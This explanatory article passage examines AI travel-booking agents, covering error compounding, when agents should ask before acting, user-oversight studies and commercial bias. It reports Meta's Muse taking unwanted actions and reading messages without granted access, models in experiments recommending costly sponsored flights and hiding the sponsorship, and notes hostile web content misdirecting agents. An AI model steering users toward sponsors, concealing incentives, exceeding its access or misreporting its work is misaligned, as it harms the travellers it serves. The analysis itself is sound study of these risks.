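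It is hard to say how common these problems are. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carried a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse, including messages about orders they had never placed. Meta called the examples isolated incidents. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by then, but dividing the number of posts by the number of downloads wouldn't give an error rate, because many of the posts came from a group set up for reporting problems and most users never write about a trip that went well. One employee did write about such a trip before the launch, describing Muse as "the third participant" in a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia.

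### How small errors add up

Suppose the Boston traveller's agent books her trip after guessing five things: whether she can leave on a Monday, which airport she prefers, how much extra she would pay for a nonstop flight, which part of Lisbon she would like, and whether she needs to check a bag. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten guesses, it falls to about 35%.

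| Number of guesses | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

An agent that makes ten guesses therefore needs to get each one right about 99% of the time to get a whole trip right nine times out of ten. If the traveller's request states two of the five facts, the agent has to guess only three, and its chance of getting them all right rises to 73%.

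In practice, errors are often related. An agent that mistakes a family holiday for a work trip may get the departure time, the connection and the hotel all wrong. In the extreme case, where five guesses are always either all right or all wrong, the agent gets the whole trip right 90% of the time rather than 59%. The average number of wrong guesses per trip is still 0.5, but they all fall on one trip in ten.

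Some wrong guesses also matter more than others. One about luggage may cost the traveller $40 at the airport, and one about the neighbourhood may mean a longer walk to dinner, but one about the dates can make every other booking useless.

### Why mistakes in travel are expensive

Each booking on a trip depends on the others, so one error can spread. Suppose the agent books the Boston traveller a nonrefundable $650 flight for the wrong week. It then books a five-night hotel room to match the flight. It has made no new mistake, but it has spent another $650 on the wrong week.

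She notices four days later, when the flight for the correct week costs $740. If the hotel allows free cancellation and has a room at the same price in the correct week, she pays $2,040 for the wasted fare, the new fare and the room, instead of the $1,300 the trip should have cost. If the room is nonrefundable too, she pays $2,690. Even if someone later reimburses her, she may have to find the extra money now or give up the trip.

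Cheap fares often carry no refund, partly because an airline can't sell a seat once the plane has left. Airlines also commonly cancel the remaining flights on a ticket when a passenger misses the first one, so a mistake about the outward journey can also leave her without a flight home. In a busy week, the right flight may have no seats left at any price.

The harm from a wrong booking depends heavily on how soon the traveler notices it. If she notices within minutes, the correct flight will probably still be available at about the original price. If the agent falsely reports that everything is in order, she might not find out until she reaches the airport.

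### Telling other people too much

An agent has to disclose some personal facts to book a trip. An airline needs the passenger's name and usually her date of birth, and a hotel abroad may ask for her passport number. But an agent that can read her email and calendar has access to far more than a seller needs, and it may disclose some of that in an attempt to help. To get her a ground-floor room, it might tell the hotel about her illness when it could have just asked for the room. It might tell a host that she will arrive alone at midnight, or send an itinerary to a shared family address and spoil a surprise.

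Some disclosures cost money directly. Suppose the traveller would pay up to $200 a night for a room that the owner would let for $150. If the agent mentions her limit while negotiating, the owner has good reason to hold out for $200, and the traveller could pay $250 more over five nights.

Other guesses put people at risk. Robb's address went to a stranger, who then spent more than 20 minutes outside his building and left angry. Robb said he was lucky to live in an apartment with security. A traveller's dates are also sensitive because they show when her home will be empty. A hotel can cancel a second room, but disclosure is harder to undo because the recipient already has the information.

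The people at risk may never have used the agent. A family booking requires the names and birth dates of everyone travelling, and messages on the traveller's phone contain facts about people who have not agreed to share them. One Meta employee in the Reuters investigation said Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Reuters reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, so this complaint is better supported than most of the others. Meta said Muse can use other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant.

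Another employee had never discussed banking with Muse, but it sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He feared they belonged to another customer. Meta said many of the messages that employees had taken for mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, invented by the model. An invented balance would expose nobody's finances, but someone who receives a balance this way can't tell whether it is invented or belongs to a stranger.

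Hostile content on a web page can also misdirect an agent into disclosing personal facts or making a purchase that the traveller never wanted.

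## When should an agent ask before it acts, and does asking work?

An agent that checks every guess with the traveller saves her little work, but one that never checks will eventually make an expensive mistake, such as buying a ticket for the wrong week. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a rule for when to ask, based on comparing the inconvenience of a question with the loss it could prevent.

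### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule comes from research on office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing.

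Horvitz began with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Suppose p is the probability that the user wants the action. If she does, acting brings her a benefit B, and if she doesn't, it does her a harm H, both measured against doing nothing. Acting therefore has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p is above a threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

Suppose the London traveller's agent thinks she wants a £600 nonrefundable flight. The fare is about to rise, so buying today would save her £60, but if she doesn't want the flight she loses the whole £600. Buying without asking is better on average only if the probability that she wants it is above 600 ÷ 660, or about 0.91.

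The agent could also ask first, which would take £1 worth of her time and attention. If she always answers correctly, the agent buys the flight only when she wants it, so asking has an expected value of £60p − £1. The agent should therefore do nothing if it is almost sure she doesn't want the flight (p below 1.7%), buy without asking if it is almost sure she does (p above 99.8%), and ask otherwise.

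Once a traveller has requested a trip, doing nothing is rarely sensible, and the agent mostly has to choose between acting and asking. Let p now be the probability that its guess is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a question. Acting on the guess has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so the agent should ask when:

(1 − p)L > c

This is the same as asking when p is below 1 − c/L. With c at £1, the rule gives very different answers for two bookings:

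| Booking | Cost of an error | Book without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable room | £5 to undo | 0.80 |
| Nonrefundable flight | £600 | 0.998 |

An agent that is 90% sure of its guess can go ahead with the room without asking, because the expected loss is 50p, but it should ask about the flight, where the expected loss is £60.

The cost of a question varies too. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else, and the same is true of an unwanted question. Waiting for the answer can also cost money. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the fare will rise by £50 before the traveller replies, the expected cost of asking rises from £1 to £6, and the threshold for the flight falls from 0.998 to 0.99.

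Horvitz also advised that a program should do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user pick. A travel agent can do the same by placing a hold, where the seller allows one, while it waits for the traveller's answer. It can also choose a room with free cancellation, which lowers L.

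### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an answer improves the expected result of a decision. Suppose airline A charges £200 with a checked bag included, and airline B charges £170 plus £50 for a bag. The agent estimates a 40% chance that the traveller will check a bag. If it doesn't ask, it books airline B, which costs her £190 on average. If it asks, it can book A when she has a bag to check and B when she doesn't, for an average of £182. The answer saves her £8 on average, so asking is worthwhile if she would pay only £1 to avoid the question.

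If the second airline charged only £20 for a bag, it would be cheaper whatever she answered, so the agent wouldn't need to ask in order to choose an airline. It might still have to ask before adding a bag to the ticket. An agent should start with questions whose answers could change an expensive choice, which usually means asking about dates before neighbourhoods.

An agent can also combine questions. If it makes five independent guesses, each 90% likely to be right, and any wrong guess would waste the same £600 fare, acting without asking has an expected loss of about £246. The agent can list all five guesses in one message, so it interrupts the traveller only once.

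### If the traveller misses the mistake

So far the calculation has assumed that the traveller notices every error the agent shows her. If she misses a share m of them, the gain from asking becomes:

(1 − p)(1 − m)L − c

For a £600 fare and a guess that is 95% likely to be right, the results are:

| Share of errors she misses | Net gain from asking | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | £29 | £0 |
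| 50% | £14 | £15 |
| 90% | £2 | £27 |

Asking is worthwhile in every row, but in the last one it removes only a tenth of the risk. For the refundable room, the threshold for booking without asking falls from 0.80 to 0.60 if the traveller misses half the errors. If she misses 80% of them, asking about the room is never worthwhile, because it can't save more than the £1 it costs.

Under the formula, the worse a traveller is at spotting errors, the less reason the agent has to ask her, although acting on its guess is no safer than before. When she is unlikely to spot an error, the agent should try to reduce the harm an error would do, for example by offering her a refundable fare.

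### If the agent's confidence is wrong

The rule also depends on p, which the agent has to estimate. An agent is calibrated if, for example, the guesses it rates as 90% likely are right 90% of the time. Suppose an error would cost £15 and the agent estimates a 95% chance that it is right. Its expected loss from acting is £0.75, so it doesn't ask. If such guesses are right only 85% of the time, the expected loss is £2.25 and it should have asked. An agent that underestimates its accuracy asks the traveller unnecessary questions.

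When the threshold for acting is high, the agent has to estimate its chance of being right very precisely. To buy a £600 ticket without asking, it has to distinguish a 99.8% chance from a 99% chance, at which the expected loss is already £6. A developer would find it hard to show that an agent is that accurate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if something succeeds n times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in n. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 600 would therefore take about 1,800 bookings in a row without a mistake.

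No traveller books that many flights. A company could pool its customers' bookings, but the average can misstate how accurate the agent is for each group. An agent that is right 99% of the time for business travellers and 71% of the time for families averages 85% if it serves equal numbers of each. In practice, an agent should ask before almost any expensive nonrefundable purchase, unless the traveller has stated everything that matters.

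Learning from approvals can also make an agent overconfident. If 90% of its proposals are right and the traveller misses half of the mistakes, she approves 95% of the proposals. An agent that counts each approval as a success will estimate its accuracy at 95%.

Most evidence on how well calibrated current travel agents are is indirect. When Chen and colleagues scored agents in Trip+ on when to ask for clarification, the right choice depended on the request and the search results, not on how serious a mistake would be. An agent could therefore score well and still buy a £600 ticket without asking when it was only 90% sure the user wanted it.

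Many of the models in UserBench guessed early and few asked too many questions. They may have been overconfident, or they may have detected their own uncertainty and answered anyway. TravelBench gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, because models there attempted requests that they had labelled as impossible. A developer therefore can't assume that the doubts a model reports when asked will affect what it does.

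### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. Both companies warn against interpreting a request too literally or too liberally. If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, for example, a model that is too literal might book a 31-hour journey to save £4, while one that is too liberal might spend £200 more on a nonstop flight on the assumption that she would be happier.

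OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the new version of its Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that the company also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out something the user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution.

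Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of OpenAI's travel examples, in which a model is about to book a business trip to London. The model should first propose exact terms, with a $4,000 cap and a 24-hour deadline. It must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

OpenAI's instruction is stricter than the ask-or-act rule. Suppose the last seat would bring the trip to $4,050, the traveller is on another flight and can't answer, and missing the meeting would cost her $10,000. Buying has the lower expected loss, but under OpenAI's instruction the agent must still stop. A fixed limit will sometimes cost her money, but it protects her when the agent overestimates its own accuracy or the value of the meeting, because the limit doesn't depend on either estimate.

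In another example Clubic describes, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The change-fee example is one of these, since hardly anyone would defend faking a death. The case would be harder if the airline offered to waive the fee for a passenger who took a flight two hours later. "By any means" might cover accepting that offer, but the traveller might have a train to catch.

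OpenAI wants models to show the guesses they rely on. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user asks for pad thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20, and an old order in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant, mention the allergy to her and ask whether to add a note. OpenAI considers it wrong to ignore the allergy or to tell the restaurant about it without asking. An AI travel agent faces the same choice if it finds a medical condition in someone's email when ordering an airline meal. Asking would let the traveler correct the agent's guess and decide whether to disclose the condition.

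OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects, which are changes an agent makes on the way to its goal. An agent moving a traveller to a better hotel might fill in her arrival time without asking, but cancelling her first room is a side effect she should know about in advance. The October update made controlling side effects a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change because the principle had previously been at the highest level.

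Permission can also lapse when the facts change. In an example Clubic reports, a model may pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change. By the same reasoning, an agent with permission to rebook cancelled flights should check with the traveller before accepting a replacement that lands at a different airport.

In an October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to the idea of value of information, since a question matters when a different answer would lead to a different action. But such documents describe how developers want models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec, as CNA reported.

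### What happened when people checked an agent's work

Asking helps only if people notice what is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old when the study appeared. Each participant did six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money changed hands. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out one step at a time.

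The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group watched the agent do everything. Another could approve, correct or replace each action before it happened, a third could edit only the plan, and the last could do both. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Fully automatic | User checks each action | User edits the plan | User does both |
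|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Booking a return flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, involving the user made no statistically significant difference to the result, but it helped with the trip to Japan. The agent had written a good plan for that trip, but while carrying it out, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When users checked each action, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%, because some of them noticed the mismatch and corrected it, though most did not.

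The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead people. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Every attempt failed in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, yet 89% of one group and 80% of the other had trusted the plan to produce a correct result. After the agent carried it out, 52% and 56% still trusted the outcome.

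He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant admitted mostly leaving the default plans alone because they looked fine. The participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, so they could have spotted the error, but the error was unusually technical. A traveller would probably notice a wrong date more easily.

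Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The researchers also rated the plan for the credit card payment as flawed, but the agent produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The study still classed participants who trusted that plan as misjudging it, which may understate how well people spotted errors.

User involvement lowered performance when the agent already had a good plan. The alarm plan was correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time without help. When people could edit the plan, some made it worse, and the success rate fell to 75–82%. Editing also lowered the quality of the flight plan, from a perfect 5 to 4.6–4.8 on the researchers' scale. The flight success rate was lower in all three groups with user involvement, though that difference could be due to chance.

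In the flight task, the user mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday, then asked for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow was Wednesday, a careful agent would have asked which day the user meant. The study appears to have counted a booking for tomorrow as correct and so rewarded agents for not asking.

GPT-3.5-turbo's success rates are weak evidence of how well agents perform in late 2026. People may still tend to accept a well-written plan, and better models may write more convincing ones. But the participants were checking someone else's request against a written description. A traveller who knows the date of her sister's wedding and is spending her own money may be more careful.

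He and colleagues concluded that involving people while the agent acts brings more consistent benefits than letting them edit the plan. Of 717 attempts that began with a top-rated plan, 235 still went wrong, and in about half of those the agent got a detail of an action wrong. For example, a traveller could approve "book the Sunday flight home" and the agent could still enter Monday's date.

### When an agent asks too often

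Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. The plan-then-execute study couldn't measure it properly, because each participant did only six tasks in one sitting. But it does show that checking takes effort. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and the researchers paid those who checked both plans and actions for ten minutes beyond the expected thirty.

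Participants who had used automated assistants more tended to be slightly worse at judging whether the agent had produced the right result. The correlation was weak and doesn't prove that experience made them careless, but it gives no reason to expect that travellers will get better at checking simply by using agents more.

In the ask-or-act formula, approval fatigue means that m, the share of errors the user misses, rises with the number of requests. Suppose a traveller misses 20% of errors when her agent asks her only about a £600 flight. If the agent's guess is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss after she checks it is £6. If the agent also asks about a dozen small matters, such as seat position and arrival time, she may start skimming and miss 60%, which raises the expected loss on the flight to £18. These figures are invented, but they show why an agent deciding whether to ask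 a trivial question should consider how it will affect the attention she gives to important ones.

A traveller can also stop the requests by granting permanent permission, as Matt Robb did with Muse, but that replaces many careless approvals with one that may cover far more than she expects. She has less reason to do this if the agent makes cheap, reversible choices without asking and groups its other questions into one message, sent at a convenient time. LookOut let users set the probabilities at which it would ask or act, and a travel agent could offer a similar setting based on amounts of money.

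Companies have a reason to add confirmations even if these catch few errors, because about half of the travellers in the Skift and McKinsey survey said that a chance to review a booking would build their trust. However, He and colleagues found no significant effect on trust when people got that chance. A company can learn whether its confirmation screen protects anyone only by counting the errors people catch with it, which it could do by putting deliberate mistakes in simulated bookings.

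### What a useful confirmation contains

A confirmation should make the expensive errors easy to see. For the Boston traveller's trip to Lisbon, it might look like this:

| Item | What she sees |
|---|---|
| Total price | $1,230 including taxes and fees: $580 for flights and $650 for the room. Your limit is $1,400. |
| Dates | Leave Boston on Monday 10 May. Five nights in Lisbon from Tuesday. Home on Sunday 16 May. |
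| Cancellation | Flights: no refund. Room: free cancellation until Saturday 8 May. |
| Guesses | You can leave on Monday. You have hand luggage only. You want a small hotel in the old town. |
| Best option left out | A nonstop flight, which would bring the total to $1,550. |

When an agent asks a traveller to approve a booking, the total price it shows has to cover the whole trip. If it asks her to approve the flight alone, she may find out only after paying that she can't afford a room, as could have happened to the reporter who tested ixigo's assistant. Showing the day of the week beside each date gives her a second way to spot a mistake, because "Saturday 15 May" looks wrong to someone planning to travel on Sunday.

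She can tell from the cancellation terms what an error would cost, so she knows which parts to read carefully. She should check the flights before she pays, but she can change her mind about the hotel until the 8th.

The agent should list its guesses separately from the facts the traveler has given it. She knows she has to be home on Sunday, but she may not know that the agent has inferred a taste for small hotels from four bookings her sister made. She should be able to correct a guess in the list without restarting the search. If a wrong guess could waste the whole fare, the agent could ask her to choose between Monday and Tuesday instead of showing a single "Approve" button, because she has to think about the day to answer. She might then miss fewer errors, though the plan-then-execute study didn't test this.

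The last row shows one option the agent rejected and why, which helps her catch a preference that the agent has mistaken for a constraint. She may decide that the nonstop flight is worth going $150 over her limit.

The agent should take these details from the seller's final checkout page, not from its own plan, since many of the failures in He and colleagues' study happened after the plan was complete. If the price or terms change after she approves, the agent needs to ask again. A cryptographic signature can later prove which terms she accepted, but not that she read them.

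She may also not reply. When a user ignored a question from LookOut, the program waited, apologised and withdrew. Horvitz had it wait longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help. A travel-planning agent can remind her before a hold expires, but if she still hasn't answered, it should let the hold lapse rather than treat her silence as approval.

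## Whose interests does the agent serve?

A traveller who answers an agent's questions honestly reveals what she would pay as well as what she wants. Suppose the Boston traveller says she would pay up to $300 extra to avoid changing planes. An agent working for her would use this to judge whether a nonstop flight is worth its price. Another agent might model her preferences just as accurately, but if its owner earns more from expensive tickets, it could use her answer to sell her a nonstop that costs $290 extra without mentioning one that costs $120 extra.

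### Who can influence a recommendation

Several companies have a financial interest in what a user books, and they can influence that choice. The agent's developer needs revenue, the booking site earns commissions, airlines and hotels want to fill seats and rooms, and advertisers pay for the user's attention.

| Route | How it can change what she books |
|---|---|
| Commission | The agent's owner earns more from some bookings than from others |
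| Ranking | A booking site lists the rooms it prefers first, and the agent looks no further |
| Advertising | A hotel pays to appear in the agent's answer or in the data it reads |
| Preferred partners | The agent checks one company's offers first, or checks no others |
| Limited inventory | The agent can't see sellers it has no connection to |

Suppose a booking site earns a 10% commission on a Lisbon room that costs $650 for five nights, and 20% on a similar room that costs $700. It earns $65 from the cheaper room and $140 from the other, so it gains $75 by steering her to the room that costs her $50 more. Her $1,400 spending cap wouldn't prevent this, because either room plus a $580 flight costs less than that.

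Limited inventory can mislead the user even if nobody intends it. An agent may truthfully report the cheapest fare it found while an airline it can't search sells a cheaper one.

Travel companies steered customers long before AI agents existed. Gary Leff, in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, notes that airline reservation systems used to do it and that Expedia and other hotel booking sites still do. He also points out that Google Flights has stayed useful although Google depends on advertising revenue, so a conflict of interest doesn't always corrupt a product.

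A conversation may be harder to resist than a list of results, because the agent can argue for one option and leave out the rest. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials which found AI models as good as humans at changing people's attitudes and behaviour. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which a persuasive chatbot led far more people to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. But when offered a dollar in place of the book, the persuaded group was not significantly less willing to keep it. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that chatbots can redirect people's choices than that people regret those choices.

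Companies can also use what a traveller tells a chatbot to choose which advertisements she sees. Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe already used chat histories this way in 2024, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024).

### Sponsored flights at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would put a company's income ahead of a traveller's interests. They had 23 models act as assistants for a flight-booking company. In its instructions, the company suggested favouring a few sponsoring airlines, whose tickets earned the company extra commission. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight that cost $1,200 to $1,500 and another that cost about half as much.

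The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok-4.1 Fast always did. The researchers then checked whether the model had disclosed the sponsorship. The table gives each disclosure rate as a range because it varied with the user's apparent wealth and, for some models, with the reasoning setting.

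| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship of an alternative it raised |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Across all models, the average non-disclosure rate was 65%. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often of these five but was the worst at disclosure, while Grok recommended it most often and was the best at disclosure. Testing only for biased recommendations would therefore miss much of the problem. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so a traveller who checked those details would have found nothing wrong. Models left out an unfavourable price in 21% of these cases on average, but the newest ones rarely did.

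Users who seemed well off, judging by details such as their occupation, got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. For DeepSeek-R1 the gap was 62 percentage points, and for Claude 4.5 Opus it was 2. To learn what drove the recommendations, Wu and colleagues gave some models the traveller's exact wealth and the company's commission rate, then fitted a logit model. In their formula, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of recommending the sponsored flight are:

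α − β(extra cost ÷ traveller's wealth) + γ(commission rate × price)

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it puts on the traveller's loss, and γ is the weight it puts on the company's gain. Most models' recommendations varied with the traveller's wealth, but fewer varied consistently with the commission. The models seem to have followed the hint in their instructions without calculating how much the company would gain, and to have recommended the sponsored flight less often when the traveller clearly couldn't afford it. Even when she had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, they recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials on average.

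Leff objects that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best, although a more expensive one-stop flight from New York to Mumbai is sometimes worth the money. Richer travellers may also be more willing to pay for a better airline. This is a fair point about real bookings, but it explains less of the experiment's results, because the study picked at random which airline was the expensive sponsor.

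He also argues that the models were just following instructions, and that the study doesn't show ChatGPT or Gemini steering real travellers. He is right about the second point, but the study does show that a sentence the traveller never sees can be enough for a company to steer a model. Following instructions also doesn't explain what happened when Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer. Most became less likely to recommend the sponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, often at rates above 90%.

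### What a traveller can ask for

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two older OpenAI models and ten open models, which anyone can download and run. They then tested whether a short addition to the traveller's request would protect her. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the traveller added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
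|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| A request to act as her independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| A request to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| A request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| A request for a neutral comparison table, then the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison table may have contributed little, despite the paper's title. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked almost as well by itself. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without that instruction. The Boston traveller can't copy the request, because she is willing to pay more for a nonstop flight. She would have to state her own rule, such as "choose the nonstop if it costs less than $300 extra".

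The choice was also unusually easy, with only two flights and a large difference in price. Any table comparing the two would include the cheaper one. In a real search with 200 flights, the agent chooses which ones to put in the table and could leave out the best.

The 46.9% figure is rough. Maier and colleagues used language models to classify the replies, and the rate of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model judged them. An early version of their software gave a rate of 4.7% because one judge reached its output limit while reasoning and never returned a verdict. GPT-4o's rate of 45% was well below what Wu and colleagues' results imply, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Maier and colleagues also ran each condition only once, with 100 trials per model, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary between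 runs. The effect of the table request is more certain, since the average for the open models stayed below 2% under all three judges.

Their results support Wu and colleagues' finding about wealth. Raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the model's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points.

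### When the booking site does the steering

A traveller could avoid a biased assistant by choosing an agent that takes no money from sellers, but that agent would still have to read websites designed to sell. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on buying things in nine simulated marketplaces, including one for short-term lodging. Each request had exactly one best answer. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, fees that appear late and warnings that stock is running out.

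Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the other sites. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, fell from 91% to 54% on a low reasoning setting. In the general shop, sponsored placement alone cut its success rate from 100% to 63%, and fees that appeared late in the purchase cut it to 83%.

Part of the problem is that agents favor what they see first. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the page, the number of runs in which agents looked at it rose from 45 to all 60, and the number in which they bought it rose from 0 to 48. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high reasoning setting found the best product 90% of the time without the sales techniques. With them, it never found the best product in 50 runs, and it bought something from the first page every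 time. Travel-planning agents could have the same problem, since a search for Lisbon hotels can run to dozens of pages.

The test was harsh because the sites never promoted the best product, whereas a real booking site often puts a good hotel near the top. The failures could also be reduced. In the ordinary-sized shop, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 52% to 90%. In the large shop, a procedure that made it determine the user's objective before browsing and check its choice before paying raised its success rate from zero to 80%.

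Ranking influences people too. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 sessions by AI agents with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did, and a low position on the list did less to deter them from inspecting a product. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used little reasoning. Ranking may therefore influence a traveller's choice less if she delegates the search than if she does it herself, provided the developer hasn't chosen a low reasoning setting to save money.

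Agents also react differently to different kinds of promotion. The models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) penalised products tagged "sponsored" but favoured those the platform endorsed. If a booking site sells "recommended" badges, a hotel could benefit more from buying one than from an open advertisement. The hotel may not need to pay at all, since *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites evidence that changing only an item's title can lead AI recommenders to show it more often.

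### Advertisements that only the agent reads

Agents often get fares and hotel listings from outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Some tools put advertisements in the data they return. The traveller doesn't see this data, so she sees an advertisement or its label only if the language model includes it in its reply.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such advertisements on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers (0.57%) in November 2026. The servers covered every subject, so little can be inferred from the figure about travel. The figure is also a lower bound, because about 160,000 more servers required a login, and commercial booking services may well be among them.

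Advertisements were rare, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 collected had an explicit "sponsored" label. About 65% of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open one to find out where it led. Most of the advertisements inserted by the tools' operators were affiliate links, which pay the operator a commission on a sale. A hotel with such a link may still be the best result, but neither the agent nor the traveller can tell whether the commission affected its place on the list.

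### What companies promise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. An audit cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that ChatGPT shows them below its answers, separate from the generated text. This keeps a hotel's advertisement out of the recommendation itself, as long as payment doesn't also affect the text.

In remarks quoted by View from the Wing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that taking money to rank a worse hotel above a better one would be "probably catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. He thought it would probably be acceptable for ChatGPT to choose the best hotel without regard to payment and for OpenAI to then take the same commission from any hotel the user books.

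Taking the same percentage from every hotel would remove OpenAI's reason to favour hotels that pay a higher rate, but OpenAI would still earn more from expensive rooms. At 10%, it would earn $20 a night from a $200 room and $13 from a $130 room. A flat fee per booking would remove that difference, but OpenAI would still earn nothing from recommending a hotel that can't be booked through ChatGPT or suggesting that a traveller stay with family. Altman's statement describes an intention, and outsiders can't confirm that ChatGPT follows it without comparing its recommendations with and without the payments.

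### Proposed remedies

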